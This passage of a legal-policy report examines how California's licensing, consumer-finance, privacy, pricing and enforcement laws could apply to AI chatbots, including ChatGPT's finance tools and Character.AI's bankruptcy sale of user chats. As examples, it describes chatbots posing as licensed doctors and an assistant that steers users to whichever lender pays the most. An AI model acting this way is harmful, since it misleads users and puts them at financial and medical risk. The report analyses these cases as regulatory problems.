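| Real estate brokerage | Negotiating property deals, or loans secured on property, for someone else and for compensation | Negotiate a purchase or a mortgage for a fee | Department of Real Estate |

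These tests are the same whether a person or a program does the work, and they can also apply to companies based elsewhere. The California Financing Law (CFL), the main licensing law for lenders other than banks, covers anyone who lends to borrowers in the state (Kaplan, Greenbacker and colleagues, 2025, *The California Financing Law*). In January 2026 the DFPI acted against Nexo Capital, which is based in the Cayman Islands, for lending to Californians without a licence. The company had made crypto-backed loans to 5,456 residents over more than four years. It had to pay $500,000 (Orrick, 2026), or about $92 per borrower. *From the CFPB to California* (Kilgarriff, Richards and Warren, 2026) counts the case among the signs of active enforcement in the state. The case did not involve AI, and a penalty of that size would be minor for a leading AI developer.

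Software that estimates the price of a house or summarises a listing probably needs no real estate licence, but a service that negotiates the buyer's offer for a fee probably does. A business can also count as a real estate broker because it lends its own money against property, under section 10131.1 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). According to the law firm Buchalter (2016), many lenders choose between a CFL licence and a real estate licence because each law exempts people licensed under the other.

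### When a chatbot becomes a loan broker

Loan brokering is the least certain entry in the table, because the statute barely defines it. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 22004* dates from 1994 and includes anyone in the business of "negotiating or performing any act as broker" in connection with a finance lender's loans. This is circular, because it uses the word "broker" to define a broker. Venable (2018), a law firm advising companies that sell lenders the details of likely borrowers, observed that this wording leaves the state considerable room to read the law broadly.

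The legislature has considered a clearer definition of "broker". AB 3207, a 2018 bill, would have listed seven acts that make someone a broker and exempted search engines and social media platforms on certain conditions, according to Allen Matkins' *California Legislature Mulls Rewrite Of "Broker" Definition In CFL* (2018). A 2019 bill would have made lenders tell borrowers who had referred them and that the lender might pay for the referral, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 642* (2019). Neither bill changed the definition. Chatbot companies would have liked an exemption like the one in AB 3207, since a chatbot that lists ten lenders does much the same job as a search engine, but one that asks about the user's income and then picks a lender looks more like a broker.

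The rules on payment are more definite. A regulation in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* bars finance companies from paying any unlicensed person or company, other than their own regular employees, "for soliciting or accepting applications for loans". Some paid referrals of business borrowers are also allowed. A licensed lender that pays a chatbot company for each consumer application therefore risks breaking the rule, even if it is unclear whether the chatbot company is a broker. The DFPI would have a simpler case against the lender, which already holds one of its licences. After the DFPI imposed a $4 million penalty this year over alleged unlicensed lending, National Law Review (2026) advised companies to check whether their referral sources and payment arrangements create licensing obligations.

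According to an opinion from the California Attorney General, a licensed mortgage broker may pay an unlicensed person for a prospective borrower's name, telephone number and address, provided that the person did not get them by soliciting borrowers for someone else. A chatbot that brings up a paying lender when the user has only asked about her rent is probably soliciting borrowers for that lender.

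### One assistant in four steps

Suppose a start-up in Sacramento offers a personal finance assistant that runs on a large AI developer's model. A first-time home buyer asks it how fixed and adjustable mortgages differ. Neither company needs a licence to explain this, just as someone who writes a book about mortgages does not. The assistant could also calculate the monthly cost of each. If it tells her which mortgage suits her, the California Consumer Financial Protection Law (CCFPL) probably applies, but that law mainly regulates how companies behave and does not itself require a licence for such advice.

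Next the assistant recommends a lender, which pays the start-up if she takes out a loan. The start-up now probably needs a licence, and which one depends on the lender. A CFL broker licence only covers loans from lenders licensed under the same law, so the start-up may need a real estate licence to arrange a home loan from a bank or credit union. If the assistant takes her application or negotiates the rate, the start-up also needs a licensed mortgage loan originator. Under Public.Law's *Financial Code section 22100*, a CFL lender or broker can only make or broker a home loan through one. Individuals hold that licence, so, as in medicine, a human has to be involved because the software cannot be licensed.

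The AI developer probably needs no licence for this step if it only charges the start-up for using the model. Its argument for not needing one would be weaker if it took a share of the lender's payment.

The user then asks the assistant to invest her savings, and it chooses and trades funds on her behalf for a monthly fee. This is investment advice for compensation, so the start-up must register as an investment adviser, with the DFPI if it is small and usually with the SEC if it manages $100 million or more. The developer could argue that it only supplies a tool, as a spreadsheet company does. That comparison is less convincing if the developer's model makes every decision and the start-up adds little except branding.

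Finally, the assistant pays the deposit on her house. If it instructs her bank to send the money, the start-up has probably not received anything to transmit, but if the money passes through an account the start-up controls, the start-up probably needs a money transmission licence. Companies can therefore avoid needing this licence by how they design a product, which is much harder with investment advice.

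The start-up carries most of the legal risk in this example because it deals with the customer and collects the fees. The developer would be responsible for the licences if it offered the same assistant directly to the public.

### ChatGPT and the bank account

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI released personal finance tools for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Subscribers can link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and ask about anything from past spending to long-term plans (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts*). OpenAI planned to extend the tools to the Plus tier and eventually more widely (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI*). More than 200 million people already ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investing and financial planning each month, according to a company figure reported by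 the Miami Herald.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which financial licences, if any, it thinks the tools require. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT can analyse balances, investments and debts but cannot move money. Money transmission is therefore not a serious concern. OpenAI is also hard to describe as a loan broker if no lender pays for recommendations.

Investment advice is a closer question. Subscribers pay for Pro, the tools show how their portfolios are performing, and Thurrott wrote that they can ask for "personalized financial advice". If ChatGPT told one of them to sell a particular fund, OpenAI would need to explain why this was not advice about securities for compensation. It might reply that the subscription pays for a general assistant, which is reasonable for someone who mostly uses ChatGPT to write emails but weaker for someone who subscribed to get the finance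 tools. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on the product. Their help may well have improved its answers, but it does not give the company a licence.

### The CCFPL and firms without a licence

A company that needs none of these licences may still be subject to the CCFPL. Legalfina's *Section § 90005* defines a "covered person" as anyone who offers or provides a consumer financial product or service to a California resident. These include loans, deposits, payments and advice "on individual financial matters", but not financial publications whose recommendations aren't tailored to a particular consumer's needs. A newspaper column about mortgages is therefore excluded, but advice from a chatbot that has read the user's bank statements almost certainly is not. OpenAI's finance tools fit the definitions about as closely as an AI product could. The statute also requires any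 ambiguity in the definitions to be resolved in favour of greater consumer protection and wider coverage.

AI suppliers can be liable too. A "service provider" provides a material service to a covered person, for example by helping to design or operate the financial product. The definition excludes those who only offer a support service of a type that businesses generally buy. The developer in the Sacramento example would rely on this exception if it rented out its standard model, but probably could not if it had built the money assistant for the start-up. Under Public.Law's *Financial Code section 90003*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violator is liable to the same extent as the violator.

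Section 90003 prohibits unlawful, unfair, deceptive or abusive practices and violations of state or federal consumer finance laws. A related section, published by Counsel Stack, requires the DFPI to interpret "unfair" and "deceptive" as courts do under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead ordinary customers. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, including one that weighs the harm to customers against the company's reasons for the practice.

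A deception case might look much the same whether or not a chatbot made the misleading claim. The DFPI reached a $1 million settlement with Yotta, a financial technology company, over its claims that customers' accounts had federal deposit insurance. According to Mondaq, the department alleged that Yotta kept saying this after moving customers' money into an arrangement without that insurance.

A practice is "abusive" only if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding of the risks, her inability to protect her interests, or her reasonable reliance on the company to act for her. An AI assistant could be abusive on the reliance ground if it sounds like a trusted adviser but steers each user to the lender that pays the most for referrals, even if everything it tells the user is true. Kilgarriff and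 colleagues note that Chopra interpreted the matching federal standard broadly when he ran the CFPB. Gibson Dunn advises companies to look closely at undisclosed referral payments.

Under Public.Law's *Financial Code section 90002*, the CCFPL does not apply to banks and credit unions acting under a charter from the federal government or another state, or to people acting under a licence from another California agency, such as real estate brokers. Most DFPI licensees used to be exempt too, but California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 825* (2025) allows the department to enforce section 90003 against them from 1 January 2026. The department can therefore use that section against a licensed lender whose chatbot misleads borrowers.

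The DFPI can also require companies to register, but it must first make regulations. By 2025 it had begun to do this for wage advances, private education finance, debt settlement and student debt relief, according to Orrick's *California DFPI releases annual activity report* (2025). The department has asked which other industries it should add, and its commissioner, KC Mohseni, said it was still considering the replies, according to Hinshaw's *Commissioner Mohseni of California’s DFPI Provides Insight into Agency’s Regulatory Priorities*. AI money assistants would be a plausible addition, though the department has not announced that it will add them.

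The DFPI can question companies that have not registered with it. It can order covered persons and service providers to answer in writing, including under oath. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 90010* also allows it to examine a company's compliance if, after giving notice, it has reasonable cause to conclude that the company offers financial products. These powers may be more useful to Chopra's technology inquiry than an early lawsuit, because outsiders cannot easily see what an assistant tells its users or who pays for its recommendations.

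In 2024 the department opened 699 investigations and took 202 public actions under the CCFPL. But it did not announce its first administrative ruling upholding such an action until May 2026, according to National Law Review's *DFPI Secures First Administrative Ruling Upholding CCFPL Enforcement Authority* (2026). That ruling concerned a debt collection and credit repair company, so it gives little guidance on whether a chatbot provides financial advice.

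### Fake AI traders

The DFPI's best-known AI cases were about fraud. On 19 April 2023 it ordered five businesses to stop selling investments that supposedly used AI to trade cryptocurrency: Maxpread Technologies, Harvest Keeper, Visque Capital, Coinbot and QuantFund. They promised daily returns of 0.6% to 4.81%, according to DFPI (2023). At the highest rate, with profits reinvested, $100 would grow to about $2.8 billion in a year. The department found that the claims about AI trading were false and that several of the businesses had paid investors with other investors' money. Maxpread presented an AI-generated avatar as its chief executive, and Harvest Keeper hired an actor to play its own.

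On 9 August 2023 the department announced similar orders against CloudFi, CoinMarketBull and Vortic United. DFPI (2023) said all three had claimed to use AI, expert traders or both. The department announced no penalties with either group of orders. BehindMLM's *AladdinBOT securities fraud D&R order from California* describes another order, concerning a business that sold investments it called "Bots".

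These orders relied on securities law. The sellers did not have the state's permission to offer the investments, and in the 2023 cases they had also lied about them, so the orders would have been justified even if the schemes had never mentioned AI. The orders are therefore a poor guide to how the department would treat a genuine AI product from an unlicensed company. No DFPI action against the developer of a general-purpose AI model appears to be public.

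The department's usual targets are much smaller. In April 2026, for example, it barred a Carpinteria man from working for securities firms and ordered a Lancaster business to stop violating the CFL, according to DFPI's *Summary of Enforcement Actions April 2026* (2026). In 2025 it took 931 enforcement actions and collected more than $13 million in penalties (DFPI, 2026), or roughly $14,000 per action, although many orders carry no penalty.

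### Bankers, advisers and lawyers outside the agency

Chopra's reference to bankers covers fewer of them than it might seem. The country's largest banks, including Chase and Bank of America, hold national charters and answer mainly to federal regulators. They are exempt from the CCFPL, and Public.Law's *Financial Code section 22050* also exempts banks and credit unions from the CFL. The CCFPL's exemption doesn't mention banks' suppliers, so it is less clear whether an AI company that builds a chatbot for a national bank is exempt too.

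Many automated investment services are also regulated mainly at the federal level. Larger advisers register with the SEC, and smaller ones can often do so if they advise clients only through an interactive website. California can still pursue these advisers for fraud, but it cannot require them to hold a state adviser licence. The CCFPL does not cover insurance either, and the state's Department of Insurance, which regulates it, is not part of the BCSA.

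Chopra's agency also doesn't license lawyers. If the home buyer in Sacramento asked her assistant to draft the purchase contract, any complaint about unlicensed practice of law would go to the State Bar, which answers to the California Supreme Court. The legislature has also dealt with lawyers separately. The AI bills it passed this summer included rules for attorneys, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

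## Consumer data, scams and pricing

Rules on personal data, false advertising and prices bind an AI company even if its product does nothing that requires a license. In New York, Chopra accused AI companies of "weaponizing" consumer data. Neither published account of his remarks includes an example. In his August blog post, he complained about technology that exploits data and drives up prices, so he may have meant that companies use what people tell a chatbot to target advertising or set individual prices, or that they sell the conversations.

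The evidence for targeted advertising is good. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reported that Character.AI's privacy policy lets the company disclose personal data for advertising. But targeted advertising is legal and very common, and "weaponizing" suggests something worse, such as pushing expensive loans at a user who has just said she cannot pay her rent. There appears to be no public evidence that a leading AI developer has done that.

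The evidence on individual pricing mostly concerns other businesses. In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings about companies that sell pricing tools to retailers. These tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff relied partly on hypothetical examples and did not study chatbots. The sale of chat records is the best documented of the three concerns, because Character.AI is trying to transfer millions of them to a new owner.

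### Privacy law and chat records

The main state law on consumer data is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). It covers a for-profit company doing business in California if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million. It also covers smaller companies that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. Every leading AI developer is large enough to be covered.

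Users can ask such a company to show, correct or delete their data, and can tell it not to sell the data. The company can't sell the data of anyone it knows is under 16 without permission, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13. Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" information, which includes data about a person's health or sex life. The contents of private messages are also sensitive, unless the business is their intended recipient. A chatbot company would argue that it is the intended recipient of whatever users type, so messages about debt may get less protection than messages about depression, which count as health data.

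The part of the CCPA closest to Chopra's complaint limits how companies can use data they already hold. The use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected the data, or to another purpose that fits what consumers would expect. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain probably does not expect the conversation to affect the price of her next hotel room.

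SB 923 expands the CCPA's right to deletion to cover data a business collected about a consumer from any source, not just from the consumer, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The legislature also passed AB 1542 this year, which would replace the right to opt out of sales of sensitive data with a broad ban on those sales, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). For 2026, at least, consumers still have to opt out, so those who don't know about the right aren't protected by it.

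The attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, an independent regulator with its own board, enforce the CCPA. Chopra's agency does not, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom lists no privacy regulator among the BCSA's departments. In October, the attorney general reached a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft, the ride-hailing company, over allegations that its app gave users no way to opt out of the sale of their data (California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026)). If Chopra's technology inquiry found a chatbot company doing the same, he would have to pass the evidence to the attorney general or the privacy agency.

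The CCPA exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which may include some of the data a money assistant gets from a user's bank. The DFPI could still use the CCFPL against a company that misused or lied about such data while offering a financial product.

### Automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency has also written regulations on automated decision-making. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on "significant decisions". These rules apply to technology that processes personal data and replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how the system reached its result, and usually let them opt out. In some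 cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

A landlord whose software rejects tenants without real human review would have to comply if the business is large enough for the CCPA to apply. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot mostly would not, because a user who asks whether to take a job still makes the decision herself. The regulations also don't count advertising as a significant decision, so they don't cover the kind of targeting Chopra may have had in mind.

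The rules on risk assessments are broader. A business must weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits before it sells or shares personal data, processes sensitive data, or trains certain automated decision systems on personal data. It has until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, and it must send its first summary to the regulator by 1 April 2028. The BCSA has no formal role in these rules, though a licensing board could discipline a clinic or broker whose automated decisions broke the board's own rules.

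### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose "Therapist" character helped inspire AB 489, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Two days later, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect users' chats. The attorneys general were already negotiating a settlement over allegations that the company's chatbots had impersonated licensed medical professionals and exposed children to sexualised conversations. The company's lawyer replied that nobody had yet offered to buy the user data or the chatbot business. Disney had agreed to license the technology and hire most of the staff, but did not want the data.

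On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had been formed a day earlier, as its opening bidder, with a bid of $10 million. The draft contract included users' profiles, the characters they had created, the contents of their chats and the company's training data, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

Forty-two attorneys general, including Bonta, objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address, and the data include risk scores for users whom the company had flagged. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician"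 characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The coalition argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data without telling anyone.

Exame's account of the contract is somewhat milder. The company would hand over its records of users' consents and deletion requests, and leave out any data it was already legally required to erase. The two accounts are compatible, because a buyer can receive a list of users' preferences without promising to respect them.

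Character.AI had been inconsistent about what it might do with the data. Its privacy policy said that it might disclose information in a sale of company assets, but a notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A chatbot can also generate promises that go beyond a company's written notices. At least one of Character.AI's chatbots told a user that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

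Bankruptcy law has a procedure for sales of customer data that conflict with a company's privacy policy. Congress created it in 2005, five years after an online toy shop, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer records to pay its creditors and the FTC and 47 state attorneys general objected. The judge must have advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman before approving such a sale, and cannot approve it if someone shows that it would violate other laws. In Character.AI's case, the judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman on 17 November but gave her a narrower role than the states had wanted (Sullivan (2026), in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*).

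The states therefore had to show that the sale would break some other law. They cited the federal law on the data of children under 13, state privacy and chatbot laws, and a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to follow state law in managing its property. The CCPA gives them limited help, because under the Act a company does not "sell" data when it transfers them in a bankruptcy to someone who takes over the business. The new owner must still honour earlier opt-outs and warn users before using their data in a materially different way. California's stronger arguments are probably about the children's data and the broken promises.

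On 24 November the judge accepted the opening bidder after a court filing named its backer, an affiliate of the private equity firm Octave (Russ, 2026, *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*). Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. The sale included the app, the brand and the AI models. The price was $24.7 million in cash, or a little over a dollar per US account, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Other benefits brought the bid to more than $32 million.

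By then, the states had won one important concession. The buyer will receive adults' chats, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and said that the data were moving so that people could keep using their accounts. That distinction is fair if the new owner does run the platform. The exclusion of minors also depends on the accuracy of the company's age records, so the sale may still include the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult.

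The sale still needs the judge's approval. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked to postpone it by a week (Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). If the judge approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around the end of the year.

Bonta represents California in this case, and Chopra's agency has no visible role. The Medical Board could have asked a court to stop Character.AI's characters from posing as physicians, but it cannot control who later buys the chats.

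### The attorney general's advisory

Bonta had made Chopra's general point 22 months earlier. On 13 January 2025 his office published a legal advisory on how existing California law applies to AI and a second on health care, in which it took the position that doctors may not delegate the practice of medicine to AI. Advisories are not law, but they give companies notice of how the state's main consumer lawyer reads the law, which makes it harder for companies to claim they didn't know.

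The general advisory relies heavily on the UCL. It warns companies not to claim that an AI system can do something it cannot, or that AI does all the work when people do some of it. Saying that a human is responsible for work that AI does is also deceptive. Claims that a system is accurate, free of bias or better than a human need some basis, and DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" would have been a good example of such a claim.

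The advisory also covers scams, such as using AI to clone someone's voice or impersonate a real person for money. A company that supplies an AI product may be liable if it knows, or should know, that customers will use the product to break the law. This part of the advisory matters most to a leading developer, because criminals can use almost any capable model to write a convincing message. It is hard to say what a developer "should know" about one customer among millions, but a court would probably look at whether the developer ignored specific warnings.

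Chopra's departments can act against some of these deceptions. The DFPI acted against the fake AI traders in 2023, and a licensing board can discipline a licensed clinic that exaggerates what its software can do. If a developer with no licence exaggerates how well its general-purpose model performs, Bonta's office or a local prosecutor would have to bring the case.

### Prices set by algorithm

Two California laws on pricing software, AB 325 and SB 763, took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. Businesses may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. SB 763 raised the maximum criminal fine for a company that breaks the state's antitrust law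 from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose two rival cafes in Oakland ask the same chatbot what to charge for a latte, and it looks up local prices before answering. The chatbot may well meet AB 325's definition of a common pricing algorithm, which does not require the competitors' data to be secret. But there is probably no violation, because the cafes have not agreed to anything and nobody has forced them to follow the advice. An AI company would face much greater legal risk if it sold landlords a rent-setting tool and penalised those who charged less than it recommended.

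Neither law forbids a company from using what it knows about customers to charge them different prices. Bonta's office has instead approached the practice through privacy law. In January 2026 it began writing to retailers, grocers and hotels to ask how they use personal data to set prices, on the theory that the CCPA's limits on data use may apply.

The BCSA does not enforce the antitrust law. It might be able to act against some businesses that use pricing software, because property managers usually need a licence from the Department of Real Estate. A case against the company that wrote the software would come from the attorney general, a district attorney or a private plaintiff.

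### Hidden fees

Chopra has talked about fees more than about algorithms. In July he said he wanted to stop people from "getting tricked or trapped into paying inflated fees", as Mondaq's *Chopra* (2026) reports. A California law, SB 478, already addresses part of this. Since 1 July 2024, it has required the advertised price of most consumer goods and services to include every mandatory charge. It does not limit prices, and the California Attorney General calls it "a transparency law".

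An AI company that advertised a chatbot for $20 a month and added a compulsory "computing fee" at checkout would probably break this rule. Optional charges, such as extra credits for heavy users, would be lawful if the basic plan worked without them. A ticket seller could also break the rule if its chatbot quoted a price without the booking fee, because the rule covers offering a price as well as advertising one. For subscriptions, the state's separate automatic renewal law requires a company to get a customer's clear consent before it keeps charging her, and to let her cancel online if she signed up online.

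Chopra's departments could act against such charges themselves for some products but not others. The BCSA has no general power to enforce SB 478 against a software company, so the attorney general or a local prosecutor would have to sue over the $20 chatbot. If the product were a personal finance assistant with a hidden monthly charge, the DFPI could bring the case itself under the CCFPL.

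## From complaint to courtroom: who can sue and what a court can order

Chopra cannot take an AI company to court in his own name. California's *Government Code section 12804.2*, which created his agency, lists its eight member bodies and gives it its predecessor's powers over them, but does not mention lawsuits. The statutes that a licensing case would rely on let particular boards, departments and prosecutors sue, and none of them names the secretary.

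Who sues depends mostly on the product. A case about a health chatbot would normally start with a licensing board, while one about a financial assistant would start with the DFPI. The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue over either.

### Who can sue, and with whose lawyers

The director of the DCA has the agency's broadest power to sue. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 321*, unchanged since 1975, the director may ask a court to stop anyone who breaks any state or federal law in a way that harms or may harm consumers. On that wording, the director could sue a chatbot company for practising medicine without waiting for the Medical Board, or sue over a hidden fee on an ordinary chatbot subscription, which the attorney general or a local prosecutor would usually handle. The section allows an injunction and "other appropriate relief" for consumers, which might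 include refunds, but it does not mention penalties. There appears to be no public record of its use against an AI company.

Chopra probably also has the most influence here. Under the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code Section 150-166* (2009), the governor appoints the director and can dismiss them at any time, so a director is unlikely to ignore a priority that the governor's cabinet secretary has publicly announced.

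California's *Business and Professions Code section 10081* lets the real estate commissioner sue in the name of the people of California to stop a violation of the real estate licensing law.

*Government Code section 11040* requires most state agencies to get the attorney general's written consent before their own lawyers represent them in a lawsuit or an administrative hearing. *California § 11041* exempts the DFPI. The legislature excluded court proceedings from the Department of Cannabis Control's exemption but did not limit the DFPI's exemption this way, so the DFPI can file and argue a case without asking anyone outside the department.

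The DCA's boards and bureaus usually rely on the attorney general's staff, but he can also authorize their own lawyers to sue. *California Air Resources Bd. v. Hart* (1993) helped establish this option. The state's Air Resources Board had sued a motorcycle dealer for civil penalties, and the trial judge dismissed the case because the board had no standing. The California Court of Appeal revived the case, holding that the attorney general could delegate the power to prosecute it, in writing, to the board's lawyers. Bonta could do the same for a licensing board that wanted to sue a chatbot company. He might prefer to keep such a case in his own office, since he is already suing OpenAI and would not want another state lawyer to take a conflicting position in a different courtroom.

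A health case from Chopra's agency would usually need the cooperation of California's attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor and does not take orders from the governor or Chopra.

### How far the boards answer to Chopra

The California state budget document *Department of Consumer Affairs* lists 27 boards and one commission under the department's "broad authority", and seven bureaus and one certification programme under its "direct oversight". Every health regulator on the list is a board, while the bureaus cover car repair, funerals, private security and similar trades. The department therefore has less control over the health regulators, which matter most for health chatbots, than over the bureaus.

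The director can veto a board's request for an injunction, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 125.5* (2023) does not allow the director to order a reluctant board to file one. If the Medical Board decided that chatbots were a distraction from dangerous surgeons, Chopra could try to persuade its members or ask the director to sue under section 321. A company facing a section 321 case might object that the legislature deliberately gave medical licensing to the Medical Board.

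California's *Business and Professions Code section 320* also allows the director to intervene in other people's cases, in any state or federal court, if they may substantially affect the state's consumers. Its wording covers the Character.AI bankruptcy, although a federal judge would apply federal rules on who may take part. Intervening costs much less than a new lawsuit and might suit an agency with few lawyers.

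### From a complaint to a judge

Suppose a man in Stockton complains to the DCA that a chatbot introduced itself as a doctor and told him to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 325-326* (2010) requires the director to receive complaints about deceptive business practices, dangers to public health and breaches of the licensing laws. The director may tell the company about the complaint and ask it to put things right for him. Section 326 also requires the director to send a valid complaint to the agency that can help the man most effectively, which here would be the Medical Board.

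The same section requires the director to look for patterns in complaints, and to pass the evidence to a law enforcement body or ask the attorney general to act. A company could plausibly call one strange conversation a glitch, but that is much harder when 200 people from different counties report the same thing.

Most complaints stop at this stage. The Medical Board referred only about one complaint in ten for further investigation in 2024–25, according to Hooper Lundy's figures, and most of those were about doctors, whom the board knows how to investigate.

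A case can next stall during investigation. The nursing board had 21 special investigators this spring, each limited to 30 cases, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). Complaints referred to its investigators had risen 64% since 2020–21, and the board wanted eight more people. It attributed much of the growth to med spas and clinics that sell intravenous drips, which are fairly new businesses whose cases each involve several people. It had not yet created complaint codes to track them. A chatbot complaint would have some of the same problems, and the investigator might also need help from someone who understands how the model works.

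The man in Stockton can supply a copy of his own conversation, but only the company knows how often its chatbot has said such things, what instructions its engineers gave it and whether anyone had warned them. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 310* (2023) lets the DCA director hold public hearings, subpoena witnesses and compel the production of documents. The DFPI can also question companies under the CCFPL. A large developer would probably dispute a broad demand, and could legitimately object that other users' chats contain private medical details. That dispute could take months before anyone decided whether the company did anything wrong.

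Regulators can often end a case at this stage without a lawsuit. A board can send a cease-and-desist letter or issue a citation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, existing law also lets the DCA director and public prosecutors seek the immediate withdrawal or correction of a misleading advertising claim and tell the public why it is misleading. That could be enough to stop a company that markets its chatbot as "your AI doctor" and has a reputation to protect.

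The DFPI can do more than the boards without going to court, because it can impose penalties through an administrative case. A company can ask for a hearing, but many settle. On 4 August a Texas-based finance company signed a consent order after the department alleged that it had made 22 loans to California businesses without a licence, broken the state's limits on interest rates and left out required disclosures, according to Orrick's *California DFPI settles with company over unlicensed commercial lending and usury violations* (2026).

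If none of this works, the board and the director have to agree to sue, and a lawyer has to file the case. Another DCA regulator, the Bureau of Automotive Repair, has described two such cases against unlicensed garages. In one, the owner had inherited a transmission repair shop and was running it without a licence because of problems with unpaid sales tax. A deputy attorney general helped the owner resolve them, and the shop is now in good standing. In the other, a lawyer sued the owner of an unlicensed body shop who had a conviction for running a "chop shop", where stolen cars are dismantled. He never came to court, so the state prepared to seek a default judgment.

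Neither outcome is likely with a leading AI developer. It cannot become compliant by filling in a form, because it cannot get a medical licence, and it will certainly appear in court. A small company that has put a "doctor" character on top of someone else's model is much more like the garages.

A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial, but even that can take months. In a price-fixing case against Amazon, Bonta asked for a preliminary injunction in February 2026, and the court set the hearing for 23 July (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental*, 2026, further down the same page of announcements). The court scheduled the trial for January 2027. If a health chatbot case followed a similar timetable, the company might replace its model twice before the judge decided whether the original was legal.

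### Three kinds of case

The table compares a licensing board's request for an injunction, a DFPI case under the CCFPL and a public prosecutor's suit under the UCL.

| | Licensing board | DFPI | UCL suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The board, with the DCA director's approval | The department, in court or through an administrative case | The attorney general, a district attorney or certain city and county lawyers |
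| What they must prove | The company broke, or is about to break, a licensing law that the board enforces | A company in consumer finance, or its supplier, treated consumers unlawfully, unfairly, deceptively or abusively | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent |
| What they can get | An injunction, restitution and the costs of the investigation | Refunds, damages, surrender of profits, limits on the business and penalties | An injunction, restitution and penalties |
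| Highest penalty | None under section 125.5 | $2,500 to $25,000 per act, with other limits by the day | $2,500 per violation |

All three are civil cases, so the state normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecution under section 2052 would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the board would have to persuade a prosecutor to bring it.

### A board's injunction

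The California Legislature's *California § 4999.9* (2025), part of AB 489, lets the boards go to court under section 125.5 and preserves any other remedy the law already gives them. A board can sue even if no patient has been injured, because section 125.5 also covers a company that is "about to" break the law. If the board wins, the judge can order refunds for people the violation injured and make the company pay for the investigation.

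AB 489 makes each use of a forbidden title a separate violation. This adds little to an injunction case, because section 125.5 has no penalty to multiply, but it matters more if someone else sues. The California Legislature noted in its summary that the bill expanded existing crimes, which could allow prosecutors to bring charges, and a UCL suit could use the separate violations to calculate a civil penalty.

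Some licensing laws let prosecutors seek an injunction even if the licensing board does not act. For professional clinical counsellors, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 4999.88* allows the attorney general or a local district attorney, as well as the board, to apply for one. If a character claims to be a licensed counsellor, any district attorney in a county where it has users could therefore sue its owner.

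An injunction can still hurt a company that faces no penalty. A judge could fairly easily order a company to stop its chatbot from claiming to be a doctor, and the company could test whether it had complied. An order not to "diagnose" anyone would be much harder to write. The company would need to know whether its chatbot could say "this sounds like depression", and a judge who could not answer that clearly would probably hesitate to sign the order. If the judge did sign, a cautious developer might stop its chatbot from discussing symptoms with anyone in California, which would cost the company more than most fines.

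### The DFPI's three tiers

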